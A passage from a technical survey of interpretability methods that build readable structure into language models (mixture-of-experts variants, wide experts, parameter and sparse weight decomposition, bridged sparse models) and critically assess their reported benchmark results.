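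The paper also describes how to eliminate superposition completely by giving every possible combination of active features its own expert. With 100 features and up to five active at once, that would take about 75 million experts, so a practical model has to allow some superposition.

### More candidates for the best match

Yang and colleagues wanted to know which changes to an ordinary MLP make its neurons easier to interpret. They trained eight-layer models to predict chess games written as text, one character at a time. Chess is convenient because the board position provides 768 known yes-or-no properties to look for, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

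Their main score, coverage, measures how well single units detect the properties. For each property, they test every unit as a detector and keep the unit and activation threshold with the best F1 score, which combines how often the detector is right when it fires with how many true cases it catches. Coverage is the average of these best scores, so it is 1 if every property has a perfect detector.

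In a preliminary study, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per MLP scored 0.53, while a narrower model with 2,048 neurons per MLP and an SAE of 4,096 latents scored 0.45. The two had similar total parameter counts, so Yang and colleagues concluded that widening a model can work better than adding an SAE.

The comparison favours the wide model, however, because it has twice as many units and only the best one counts towards the score. Suppose each unit had a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching a given property well. A set of 8,192 units would contain a match 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a set of 4,096. Korznikov and colleagues raised the same concern about SAEs when random latents did well at single-latent classification.

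The two scores also come from different parts of the network, the wide model's from neurons inside an MLP and the SAE's from latents trained on the residual stream. An SAE with 8,192 latents trained on the narrow model's MLP would remove both differences. The result is still useful to a designer with a fixed number of parameters, but it doesn't show that a typical neuron in the wide model is clearer than a typical latent.

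Sparse activation generally raised coverage too, especially in larger models, though the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

### Routing to the sparsest expert

These findings led to MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model with two changes. Its experts use ReLU instead of GELU, a smoother function whose output is almost never exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert and favours the experts with the fewest.

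Counting active neurons directly would mean running every expert, which would defeat the purpose of routing. MoE-X estimates the number instead. It treats an expert's input weights as random draws from bell curves and uses their averages and spreads to calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's input on the current token. The estimate is:

expected active neurons = number of neurons × Φ(μ/σ)

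Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If two experts each have 2,048 neurons, one with a μ/σ of 0 has an estimated 1,024 active neurons and one with a μ/σ of −1 has about 325, so the router would select the second. The estimates closely tracked the true counts. Because the routing scores depend on the experts' own weights, training an expert to receive more tokens also pushes it towards sparser activations.

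The main chess comparison matches the models by the number of neurons that run on each token. It adds a second score, reconstruction, which measures how well the whole board can be predicted using only units that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. Switch is a standard expert design, and PEER and Monet use many small experts.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
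| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

MoE-X beats the dense model on both coverage and reconstruction at nearly the same loss. Its coverage is almost identical to Switch's, so its changes helped mainly with reconstruction. The number of units matters here too, because Switch and MoE-X have 16,384 neurons to choose from and the dense model has 4,096.

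The table does not include an SAE. In a separate comparison across model sizes, Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X scored higher than a dense model plus SAE with the same total parameters. But MoE-X's coverage in the table (0.428) is lower than the SAE's in the preliminary study (0.45) and well below the plain wide model's (0.53). The set-ups may not be comparable, but the evidence that MoE-X outperforms SAEs on chess is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

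Most of the gain in reconstruction came from ReLU. Adding ReLU experts to the standard design raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the new router raised it further to 0.840. Without ReLU, the router had little effect on reconstruction and slightly lowered coverage.

MoE-X also benefited from starting with the weights of a trained dense model. When Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, below the 0.674 of a dense model that they had simply trained for longer. They attribute the lower score to each expert learning more slowly because it processes only a quarter of the tokens.

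### The same design on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues trained each model on ordinary text from web pages and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On one standard test set, the small dense model scored 22.8, Switch 18.4 and MoE-X 19.4. The expert models had the advantage of using more parameters on each token, 180 million compared with the dense model's 124 million. Running the dense model on its SAE's reconstructions raised its perplexity to 31.6, but this matters only if the SAE stays in the model while it runs.

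To measure readability, they had a language model describe and score 1,000 randomly chosen units, much as Korznikov and colleagues did for SAE latents. This avoids the problem with coverage, since having more units doesn't improve a random unit's score. Small MoE-X scored about as well as the small dense model's SAE.

The paper's claim to surpass SAEs on text is based on medium MoE-X scoring higher than that SAE. But medium MoE-X has 555 million active parameters, while the SAE was trained on the 124-million-parameter model. The comparison doesn't include an SAE trained on the medium dense model, so the improvement could come from the larger model size.

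### Monet's many small experts

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) takes the resemblance between experts and SAE latents further. It aims to have each expert represent one concept, so that the expert serves as a latent. The abstract describes building sparse dictionary learning into the model's training to avoid the loss of performance from running a model on SAE reconstructions. An independent explanation of *Monet* gives the number of experts as about 250,000 per layer, and describes removing abilities such as Python coding by switching off the experts responsible.

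Scoring 250,000 experts separately would be slow, so Monet uses product keys, which identify each expert by a pair of smaller keys. A router with 500 keys of each kind could score all 250,000 pairs by computing only 1,000 scores. Hundreds of experts share each key, so an expert can't receive a high score independently of the others. Yang and colleagues suspect that this sharing explains Monet's low chess scores.

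They didn't test that explanation, and the chess scores come from a group proposing a competing design. Their test also measured whether individual neurons match facts about a board, which is different from finding experts for whole subjects that an operator could remove. Still, it shows that having very many sparse units doesn't guarantee a high coverage score.

*A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a status report on LessWrong, describes an attempt to build on Monet and PEER. Its author argues that even a failure could be informative if it explained why SAE-style features are harder to build into a model than to extract from one.

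### Neurons inside released expert models

MoE-X and Monet are special designs, but most people use standard expert models built for performance. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 released models, some expert and some dense, including Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen3. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, they trained small classifiers to recognise the concept from 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept probably has its own neuron, whereas if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across them.

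The expert models did better at every number of neurons, with the largest gap at one neuron. Single expert neurons often had nearly perfect F1 scores. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Among the expert models, those that run a smaller share of their experts on each token did better. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3, which runs about 6%.

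Much of this advantage could come from the router. Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples but tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive, without using any neuron, has an F1 of about 0.95. They describe the router as a coarse filter but don't report how well such a classifier would do.

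They also chose the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives expert models many more chances at a high score than dense models. If an expert receives 6% of the 5,000 sample tokens, only about 75 remain for testing, so the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck.

A fairer test would use all the tokens and count a neuron as zero whenever its expert doesn't run, as in the wide-layer formula. Yang and colleagues scored neurons this way on chess and still found higher scores for Switch than for the dense model. This supports Herbst and colleagues' general conclusion, but the difference was smaller, and Switch again had the advantage of more candidate neurons.

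### Describing whole experts

If each expert receives related tokens, a researcher might describe the expert as a unit instead of examining its neurons. Herbst and colleagues tried this on hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3. They looked for the text on which each expert contributes most to the residual stream, measured by the length of its output vector times its routing weight. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, then wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from 20 such passages and the tokens the expert promoted.

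The same model then had to distinguish 10 passages that activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts in the layer. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes abbreviations from role-playing games.

To test whether experts have the effects their descriptions predict, the researchers picked 30 OLMoE experts and wrote prompts for each. They ranked the experts in the same layer by how much each one's output directly raised the score of an expected word. The expert that the prompt was written for was usually among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

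These results are less impressive than they sound, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts per token. Any active expert that makes a positive contribution therefore ranks in the top eight, while a randomly chosen expert would be inactive for 87.5% of tokens. The rank-one results are better evidence. The test also used no ablation, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters. But merging clusters can hide differences but not create them, so this measure tends to rise with finer clusters even for an expert on a broad subject. The individual examples are stronger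 evidence for the conclusion than this trend is.

A description of an expert is also much less detailed than a set of SAE latents, because one expert may contain thousands of neurons. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that each expert has only one meaning. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) proposes a different unit in its title, the path a token takes through the experts.

### Giving each expert its own coordinate

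None of these designs stops experts from writing to the same coordinates. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, prevent this by letting every expert read the whole residual stream but write only to its own coordinates. Their language models have 768 experts per layer, one for each residual coordinate. The router picks 38, and each passes the full input through eight neurons and writes a single number to its coordinate. The experts in that layer leave the other coordinates unchanged. In the earlier example, French and brackets would affect different coordinates.

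The first test of the design used an artificial task with 32 hidden causes. Each cause produced two noisy patterns, and the network had to predict one from the other. Standard and wide experts were equally accurate, and their routing was about equally informative about the cause. But with wide experts, individual coordinates depended on fewer causes, and removing one expert's coordinates affected predictions for fewer causes. Routing alone therefore didn't separate the causes in the output.

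The team then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of science text and computer code, with two runs for each design. The wide-expert models had a loss of 2.417, slightly better than the dense models' 2.452, with almost the same compute per token. The standard expert models reached 2.22, using 3.3% more compute per token and a third more parameters than the wide-expert models. With separate coordinates, experts therefore achieved only about 15% of the improvement that standard experts made over the dense models, although some of that difference may come from the standard experts' extra parameters.

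### A score for descriptions that fit only one coordinate

To measure readability, Mankash and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, as a judge. For each of 100 coordinates in each of the 19 layers, they ranked 1,024 new passages by the coordinate's highest activation on any token. The judge wrote a description from the top 20 passages and then rated how well that description fitted the next 20.

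A vague description such as "computer code" can fit many coordinates. The researchers therefore also had the judge rate each coordinate's passages against a description borrowed from another coordinate. If r is the average rating with the right description and q the rating with the borrowed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

A description that fits no better than a borrowed one scores 0. As a second control, they rotated the activations at random and repeated the whole procedure. If the rotated coordinates score as well as the originals, the model's own coordinates have no special meaning. They also trained TopK SAEs on the same output vectors.

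| Units | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard expert coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Wide-expert coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| SAE on the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 | – |
| SAE on the wide-expert model | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 | – |

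The judge rates the right descriptions similarly across models, so nearly all of the wide-expert model's advantage comes from the ratings of the borrowed ones. Its descriptions are more specific to one coordinate than the other models' descriptions, but not much more accurate. This specificity helps anyone who wants to find the unit for a particular concept. Only the wide-expert model scores clearly better in its own coordinates than in rotated ones.

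Its coordinates also score about as well as the SAE on the dense model. They score 0.035 higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070, so the SAE could be equally good. A better SAE might also close the gap. The team trained each SAE on about 12 million activation vectors, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, and 52% of the latents in the dense model's SAEs never became active.

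The score also doesn't count how many concepts each method finds. An average SAE on the dense model has about 5,800 active latents, while the wide-expert layer has 768 coordinates. The chess score had the opposite problem, because it rewarded a larger set of units even if most were unreadable.

The judge examined only one trained model of each design. The confidence intervals cover the choice of layers and coordinates but not the variation between training runs, so a second run could give a different gap. The same language model wrote and rated every description, with no human check.

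Separate writing may not be the only cause. Each wide-expert coordinate is zero on about 95% of tokens, while the coordinates of the dense and standard expert models are almost never zero. Testing a dense model that keeps only its 38 largest outputs would show how much of the benefit comes from sparse outputs alone.

The separation applies only to what the experts write in one layer. Attention can still write to any coordinate, and the same coordinate can mean different things in layers 3 and 8, although both layers add to the same running total.

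### Changing the model through its coordinates

Mankash and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates are useful for steering. They recorded the seven largest coordinate values from one refusal to help build a bomb, and added these values to the model's activations on 100 other requests of the same kind. In all 100 cases, the most likely next token became one that could begin a refusal. Random sets of seven coordinates did this in about 7 cases on average. In the dense model, the same procedure produced no new refusals.

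A dense model's seven largest coordinates are a weak alternative, because its concepts are spread over many coordinates. The team didn't try the dense model's SAE latents, or the difference between average activations, which beat SAE steering in the work described earlier. They also checked only one token, "not" after "I am", and didn't see whether the model went on to refuse.

In another example, the researchers traced four coordinates whose labels concerned numbers and measurement, and which helped the model complete "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Removing all four lowered the word's probability only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere. The researchers chose this example from 76 candidates because it worked well.

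### Why standard experts look both better and worse than dense models

Yang and Herbst each found that standard experts had cleaner units than dense models, but Mankash and colleagues found that their units were less readable. These results are compatible because the studies measured different parts of the layer. An earlier, smaller test by Mankash and colleagues agreed with their main result, with a specificity of 0.193 for standard experts and 0.388 for a dense model.

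Yang and Herbst scored the neurons inside the experts. The nonlinearity makes neurons more likely than output coordinates to have individual meanings, and the router also limits which text reaches each neuron. Mankash scored the layer's output, after each expert's output matrix has mixed its neurons and the layer has added the experts' outputs together. Even if each neuron has a single meaning, an output coordinate can mix several, as in the example of French and brackets.

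Mixing explains why standard experts don't have readable output coordinates, but a dense layer also mixes its neurons, so mixing doesn't explain why the standard experts score even lower. The rotation control suggests that this difference comes from the output vectors as a whole, because neither model's coordinates are any better than random directions. In the standard expert model, more than half of the top passages were computer code, and different coordinates often shared the same passages. Broad descriptions of code therefore fitted many coordinates, which raised the borrowed scores.

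The choice of site also affects the comparison with SAEs. Arora and colleagues found that SAEs lost most of their advantage in circuit size when the baseline was MLP neurons instead of MLP outputs. Mankash and colleagues compared their SAEs only with outputs, so the dense model's neurons might have scored closer to the 0.489 of its SAE. For the same reason, someone studying a standard expert model should start with the neurons inside its experts.

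## Rewriting a trained dense model in sparse parts

Retraining a large dense model with sparse weights would take far too much compute, so researchers have looked for ways to rewrite the trained model instead. The rewritten model has parts with few connections, or depends on only a few of its parts for each input. Some methods make the new parts add up to the original weights exactly, while others only match a layer's output. It matters how closely the two models match, because a readable part explains the original model only if the original has that part too.

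### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one. A bridge links the two residual streams before every attention layer and every MLP. The bridge's encoder, a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's. Its decoder, a single matrix, converts them back. Each bridge is therefore a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's channels, and that model's own weights connect these channels to later ones.

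Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and its bridges must meet two conditions. Each model's activations must be predictable from the other's, and mixed forward passes, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, must give nearly the same predictions as the dense model. Mixed passes can reveal errors that comparing activations misses, because a small error in the activations can change the predictions a lot if later layers are sensitive to it.

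To explain the dense model, the researchers find a circuit in the sparse one, choose a node by hand and change its activation. The decoder turns this change into a change in the dense model's activations. They tried this on two tasks, using four-layer models:

- **Quotation marks:** one channel of the sparse model tracks whether a string began with a single or a double quote. On a double-quoted string, moving the channel towards its single-quote value sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote.
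- **Colons:** a line such as "while True" should end in a colon, and "return True" in a new line. One channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". Giving it that value on a "return True" line made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested one hand-picked channel per task and used a separate sparse model for each task. The edits also don't show that the two models compute the quote type the same way. The dense model might respond to a direction it doesn't normally use, and the sparse model could use different steps from the dense model between one bridge and the next.

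Training the sparse model still takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text that involves one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition works on the dense model's own weights, without training a second language model. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the network's weights θ as a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, each with the same shape as the full set of weights, and trains the components with three losses:

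- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original network's output and the output when only the most important components are present.
- **Simplicity:** the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the active components, with p between 0 and 1.

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it maps each of its separate input directions to an output direction. Penalising them encourages each component to use few directions in few layers. The method decides which components are important for an input using gradient-based estimates like those in circuit analysis.

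The triangle example from the first section shows what a good decomposition looks like. Its weight matrix has one column per feature:

W = [d₁ d₂ d₃] = [d₁ 0 0] + [0 d₂ 0] + [0 0 d₃]

When only feature 1 is present, the first component alone gives the same output as the full matrix. Adding back any fraction of the other components changes only negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both present, their two components reproduce the network's output, including the error caused by interference. The sum can have three components even though the network has only two neurons, so the method can separate features in superposition.

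Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In the first, which resembled the network above, the method found a component for each feature. The second network computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. In both of these, the method found a component for each function. All the results matched the known mechanisms to within a small error.

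The method was hard to scale because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Its gradient estimates can also be wrong, and Braun and colleagues list sensitivity to training settings as another problem. The minimality loss removes all the unselected components together, so, like circuit searches, it can miss components whose effects cancel.

### From random to adversarial ablation

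Later versions replace these large components with subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix and is the outer product of two vectors, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains, an extra matrix holds whatever the subcomponents don't capture, so that together they add up exactly to the original weights. Training keeps this remainder small, and the model should work without it.

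A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m that can lie anywhere between g and 1:

weights used at a token = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ + part of the remainder

A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay fully on, but the output should hardly change if one with g = 0 is set anywhere between off and fully on. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an earlier version of the method picked the multipliers at random. The newest version, published in May 2026, also uses gradients to search for the multipliers that change the output most.

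Two penalties keep the subcomponents few and simple. One lowers the importance values, and the other penalizes subcomponents that matter on a large share of tokens. The researchers added the second partly because some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

The team applied the method to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 at each token. The table leaves out the rest. Its last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

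| Weights in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random multipliers | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The 205 subcomponents used on a typical token therefore predict text only as well as the original model did about 12% of the way through training. Much of what the model learned later must depend on subcomponents the method marks as unimportant, or on the combined effect of many small ones.

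Adversarial tests reveal the same problem. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers and 25.3 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting all of the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67. A long enough search can therefore badly damage the model's predictions using only changes that should be harmless according to the decomposition. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so it's unclear how many steps a good decomposition should withstand.

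*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared the decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs with each. The decomposition harmed predictions less at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active parts. However, it had trained to match the model's final output, while each transcoder had trained to match activations inside the model. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better when the test differed from its training.

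The researchers also compared readability. They showed a language model several passages on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

The method used about the same number of subcomponents when the number available ranged from half to four times that of the main run. Having more available didn't make it split broad subcomponents into narrow ones, unlike SAEs and transcoders, where such splitting is common. The ablation rule explains why. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one of them as important, the random multipliers would often leave several of the others partly on, and the output would be wrong.

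The method also works on attention layers, where a single subcomponent can span several heads. In one layer, a query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", and a key subcomponent responds to "there" and "it" in phrases like "there is". Most query and key subcomponents had weights in every head. This is only weak evidence that the heads work together, so the researchers also traced three attention behaviours in detail.

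If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers used the subcomponents to rewrite how the model predicts emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project on the same model, reports that fine-tuning worked better when restricted to one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

Circuits that the model uses on almost every token are harder to separate, because each is unnecessary on only a few inputs. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* thought the method would work poorly if a layer had many such circuits.

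### Two sparse matrices for one dense matrix

Sparse Weight Decomposition, published in August 2026, makes the connections themselves sparse. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. This adds a layer of units between A and B. Each unit computes a weighted sum of a few inputs, using the weights in one column of A, and passes it to a few outputs, using the weights in one row of B.

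Suppose four inputs each connect to four outputs with a weight of 1, which makes 16 connections. A single unit that adds the inputs and sends the total to each output does the same thing with eight. Most matrices don't simplify this neatly, so the product is usually an approximation. The method minimises

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the model's activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights in A and B. It improves one matrix at a time while holding the other fixed, setting the smallest weights to zero as it goes. Because W is already known, the sample only has to show which kinds of input matter most, and a small one is enough.

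*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* compared its method with transcoders and parameter decomposition on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. Before looking for circuits, the researchers required each replacement to give the full model the same loss to within 0.001. The new method reached that level with 16,384 tokens of text, while the transcoders used about 2 million. Parameter decomposition with its original objective never reached it, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so the researchers used a version trained to match the matrix's output. They chose the settings for this competing method themselves, but the result suggests that parameter decomposition may not transfer easily to other models.

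The researchers then ranked the units for four tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun and completing a year range with a later year. At matched loss, it took fewer connections to preserve or damage the behaviour with sparse factors than with either alternative. The same was true for single matrices in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

On the year task, with ablated units set to zero, the sparse factors needed 12,303 connections and the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. However, the two were not compared at matched loss. The sparse factors used a sparser setting that raised the model's loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

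Each transcoder latent connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so 184,320 connections make up 48 latents. In the sparser setting, a unit has 768 connections on average, so 12,303 connections make up about 16 units. The sparser circuit therefore has about a third as many units, each with about a fifth as many connections. The fivefold reduction per unit comes directly from the limit on nonzero weights, which the transcoder didn't have. A unit with 768 connections is still far harder to read than Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit, which has nine edges in total.

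This set-up was also unusual for a transcoder, which normally replaces a whole MLP. In another comparison, the transcoder replaced the whole MLP, and sparse factors were used for both of the MLP's matrices. Damaging a behaviour often took fewer connections with sparse factors, but the transcoder was competitive on several other measures.

As a control, the researchers split the same GPT-2 matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly, using its singular directions in one version and random directions in the other. Both versions needed more connections than the sparse factors, so the added layer of units doesn't by itself explain the smaller circuits. When circuit size was counted in units instead of connections, the dense factors did about as well as the sparse ones on some tasks.

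### Replacing every matrix, or using no data

Small errors add up when every matrix is an approximation. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with approximations that had about 68% fewer nonzero weights, and the resulting model had a loss of 3.90. They then fine-tuned the nonzero weights on ordinary text, keeping the zeros fixed, which lowered the loss to 3.44.

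They compared this model with one trained from scratch with sparse weights, following the recipe of Gao and colleagues. The sparse-trained model had the same number of nonzero weights and reached a loss of 3.45 after training on 2.9 billion tokens. The sparse factors used only 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The two models had similar circuit sizes on two tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt its performance or even improved it.

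The sparse-trained model is a poor substitute for the models of Gao and colleagues. The researchers evaluated it 58% of the way through its training schedule, when about 32% of its weights were still nonzero, compared with about 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. They also looked for its circuits only among MLP neurons. The comparison shows that rewriting a trained model can produce moderate weight sparsity with little compute, but it doesn't test extreme sparsity.

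A variant of the method uses no text and makes AB as close as possible to W. When AB had a quarter as many nonzero weights as W, this variant's relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the version fitted to activations preserved the model's predictions better, because its errors affected inputs that the model rarely receives.

The no-data units still gave small circuits. On a task that involved completing a Python function's documentation, three units preserved 96% of the behaviour. However, only one matrix had been rewritten, and the rest of the model ran as usual. Three units may have been enough because that matrix contributes little to the task.

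There is little evidence that the units have clear meanings. The researchers used a language model to label six highly ranked units from the year task, and four of the labels concerned numbers or measurements. The labels came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and many of the quoted passages are about lobsters, including their lengths and the years biologists named them. A much broader sample would be needed to tell whether the units respond to numbers in general.

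### Many sublayers for one dense layer

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) replaced an MLP with a Mixture of Decoders. They argue that transcoders reproduce layers poorly because each active latent can write in only one direction. With 32 active latents, a transcoder's output for a token lies in a space of at most 32 dimensions, out of 768 in GPT-2 Small.

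In a Mixture of Decoders, a gate picks a few sublayers for each token, much as a router picks experts. All the sublayers use the same hidden neurons z and the same output matrix D, but each has its own list of factors c that rescales the output coordinates:

output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_N c_N) × Dᵀz, multiplied coordinate by coordinate

The gate values a are zero for every sublayer the gate doesn't pick. Suppose Dᵀz is (2, −1), and the gate picks two sublayers with factors (1, 3) and (0.5, −1), giving them weights of 1 and 2. The weighted sum of the factors is (2, 1), and multiplying it elementwise by Dᵀz gives the output, (4, −1).

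Sharing D allows a very large number of sublayers. The GPT-2 version has 21,490 sublayers and about 38 million parameters, whereas giving each sublayer its own output matrix would require about 51 billion parameters. A sublayer can also write in as many directions as D can, as long as none of its factors is zero.

Oldfield and colleagues trained each new layer to match the original MLP's output on 480 million tokens, using four models with up to 3 billion parameters. They mainly compared their method, the Mixture of Decoders, with transcoders that had the same number of parameters. They report that, across 108 trained layers, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the model's predictions better at the same level of sparsity. It was also competitive on 34 tests of whether individual parts could detect or steer a concept.

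The sparsity levels aren't equivalent because the methods count different things. An active latent writes one fixed direction, while an active sublayer transforms thousands of hidden neurons, nearly all of which may be active. In the extreme case, one sublayer that is always on and has every factor equal to 1 could copy the original MLP exactly. This would give perfect accuracy with the lowest possible count of active parts, but it wouldn't explain how the MLP works. The probing and steering tests are therefore better evidence of readability than the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. A sublayer's label can suggest when it runs, but a reader would still have to work out what it does with the hidden neurons.

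### Does a readable part belong to the original model?

| Method | The readable part | What ties it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | A node in a second, sparse model | Similar activations at every sublayer and similar predictions in mixed passes |
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the original weights | The pieces and remainder add up to the weights, and predictions should survive ablation |
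| Sparse Weight Decomposition | A unit between two sparse matrices | The product of the matrices approximates the original matrix or its output |
| Mixture of Decoders | A sublayer of a new layer | The new layer's output approximates the original's |

Parameter decomposition has the strongest claim to describing the model's mechanisms, because its pieces are made of the model's own weights. But pieces can add up to the right weights without being mechanisms, as do the random dense factors used as a control for Sparse Weight Decomposition, which sum exactly to the original matrix. The evidence for a particular piece is that the model still works when the supposedly unneeded pieces are removed, and the decomposition passes that test only against fairly weak adversaries.

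The units in Sparse Weight Decomposition are more like a convenient summary of a matrix. According to the paper, they can change with the sample of text, the starting point and the sparsity limit. Fine-tuning further weakens their link to the original model, because it trains the new weights to predict text rather than to match that model.

The most direct check is to use a part found in the substitute to change the original. The bridge experiments did this, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* includes a small example. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the researchers edited GPT-2's original matrix using the inputs that one unit reads. This increased the model's preference for "down" over "left" by 0.216 from a starting value of 3.26, with almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. However, the researchers chose the direction of the output change themselves,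 so the test is evidence only for the unit's input connections.

The question matters less if people run the substitute instead of the original, because its parts are then native units of the model in use, whether or not the original had them. Oldfield and colleagues intend this use, which is why they put so much weight on preserving accuracy. Someone investigating why an existing model behaved in a certain way can't switch to the substitute, because the original produced the behaviour.

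## Comparing the approaches on the same models and tasks

Interpretability researchers have two large shared benchmarks, one for sparse autoencoders and one for methods that locate circuits and features. Both rank post-hoc tools on a fixed set of trained models, so neither can show whether building in structure through a different architecture or training procedure would have made a model easier to understand.

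### What the shared benchmarks rank

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, most of them on one layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. Its eight measures include reconstruction, the quality of automated descriptions, how well a single latent recognises a labelled concept, and whether editing a few latents changes one property without changing others. In one test, a classifier that should recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender. The experimenters remove the latents most closely linked to gender and record how much the classifier improves.

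No design scored best on every measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange broad and narrow features in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did better on most tests of separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the measures into one score, partly because different users need different things from an SAE.

Even the rankings of similar SAEs are unreliable. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on the gender test and a related test can get worse the longer an SAE trains. For four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences reliably larger than chance variation. Different scores also ranked the variants almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08.

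Researchers can't simply add built-in designs to this benchmark because of its reconstruction score, which runs from 0 (no better than zeroing the layer) to 1 (no damage). Suppose a dense model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 10 with the layer zeroed and to 3.35 with an SAE's reconstructions. The SAE scores 0.95. A sparse model that people read through its own neurons needs no reconstruction, so it would automatically score 1, even if its loss were 3.6 and it predicted text worse than the dense model does with the SAE in place.

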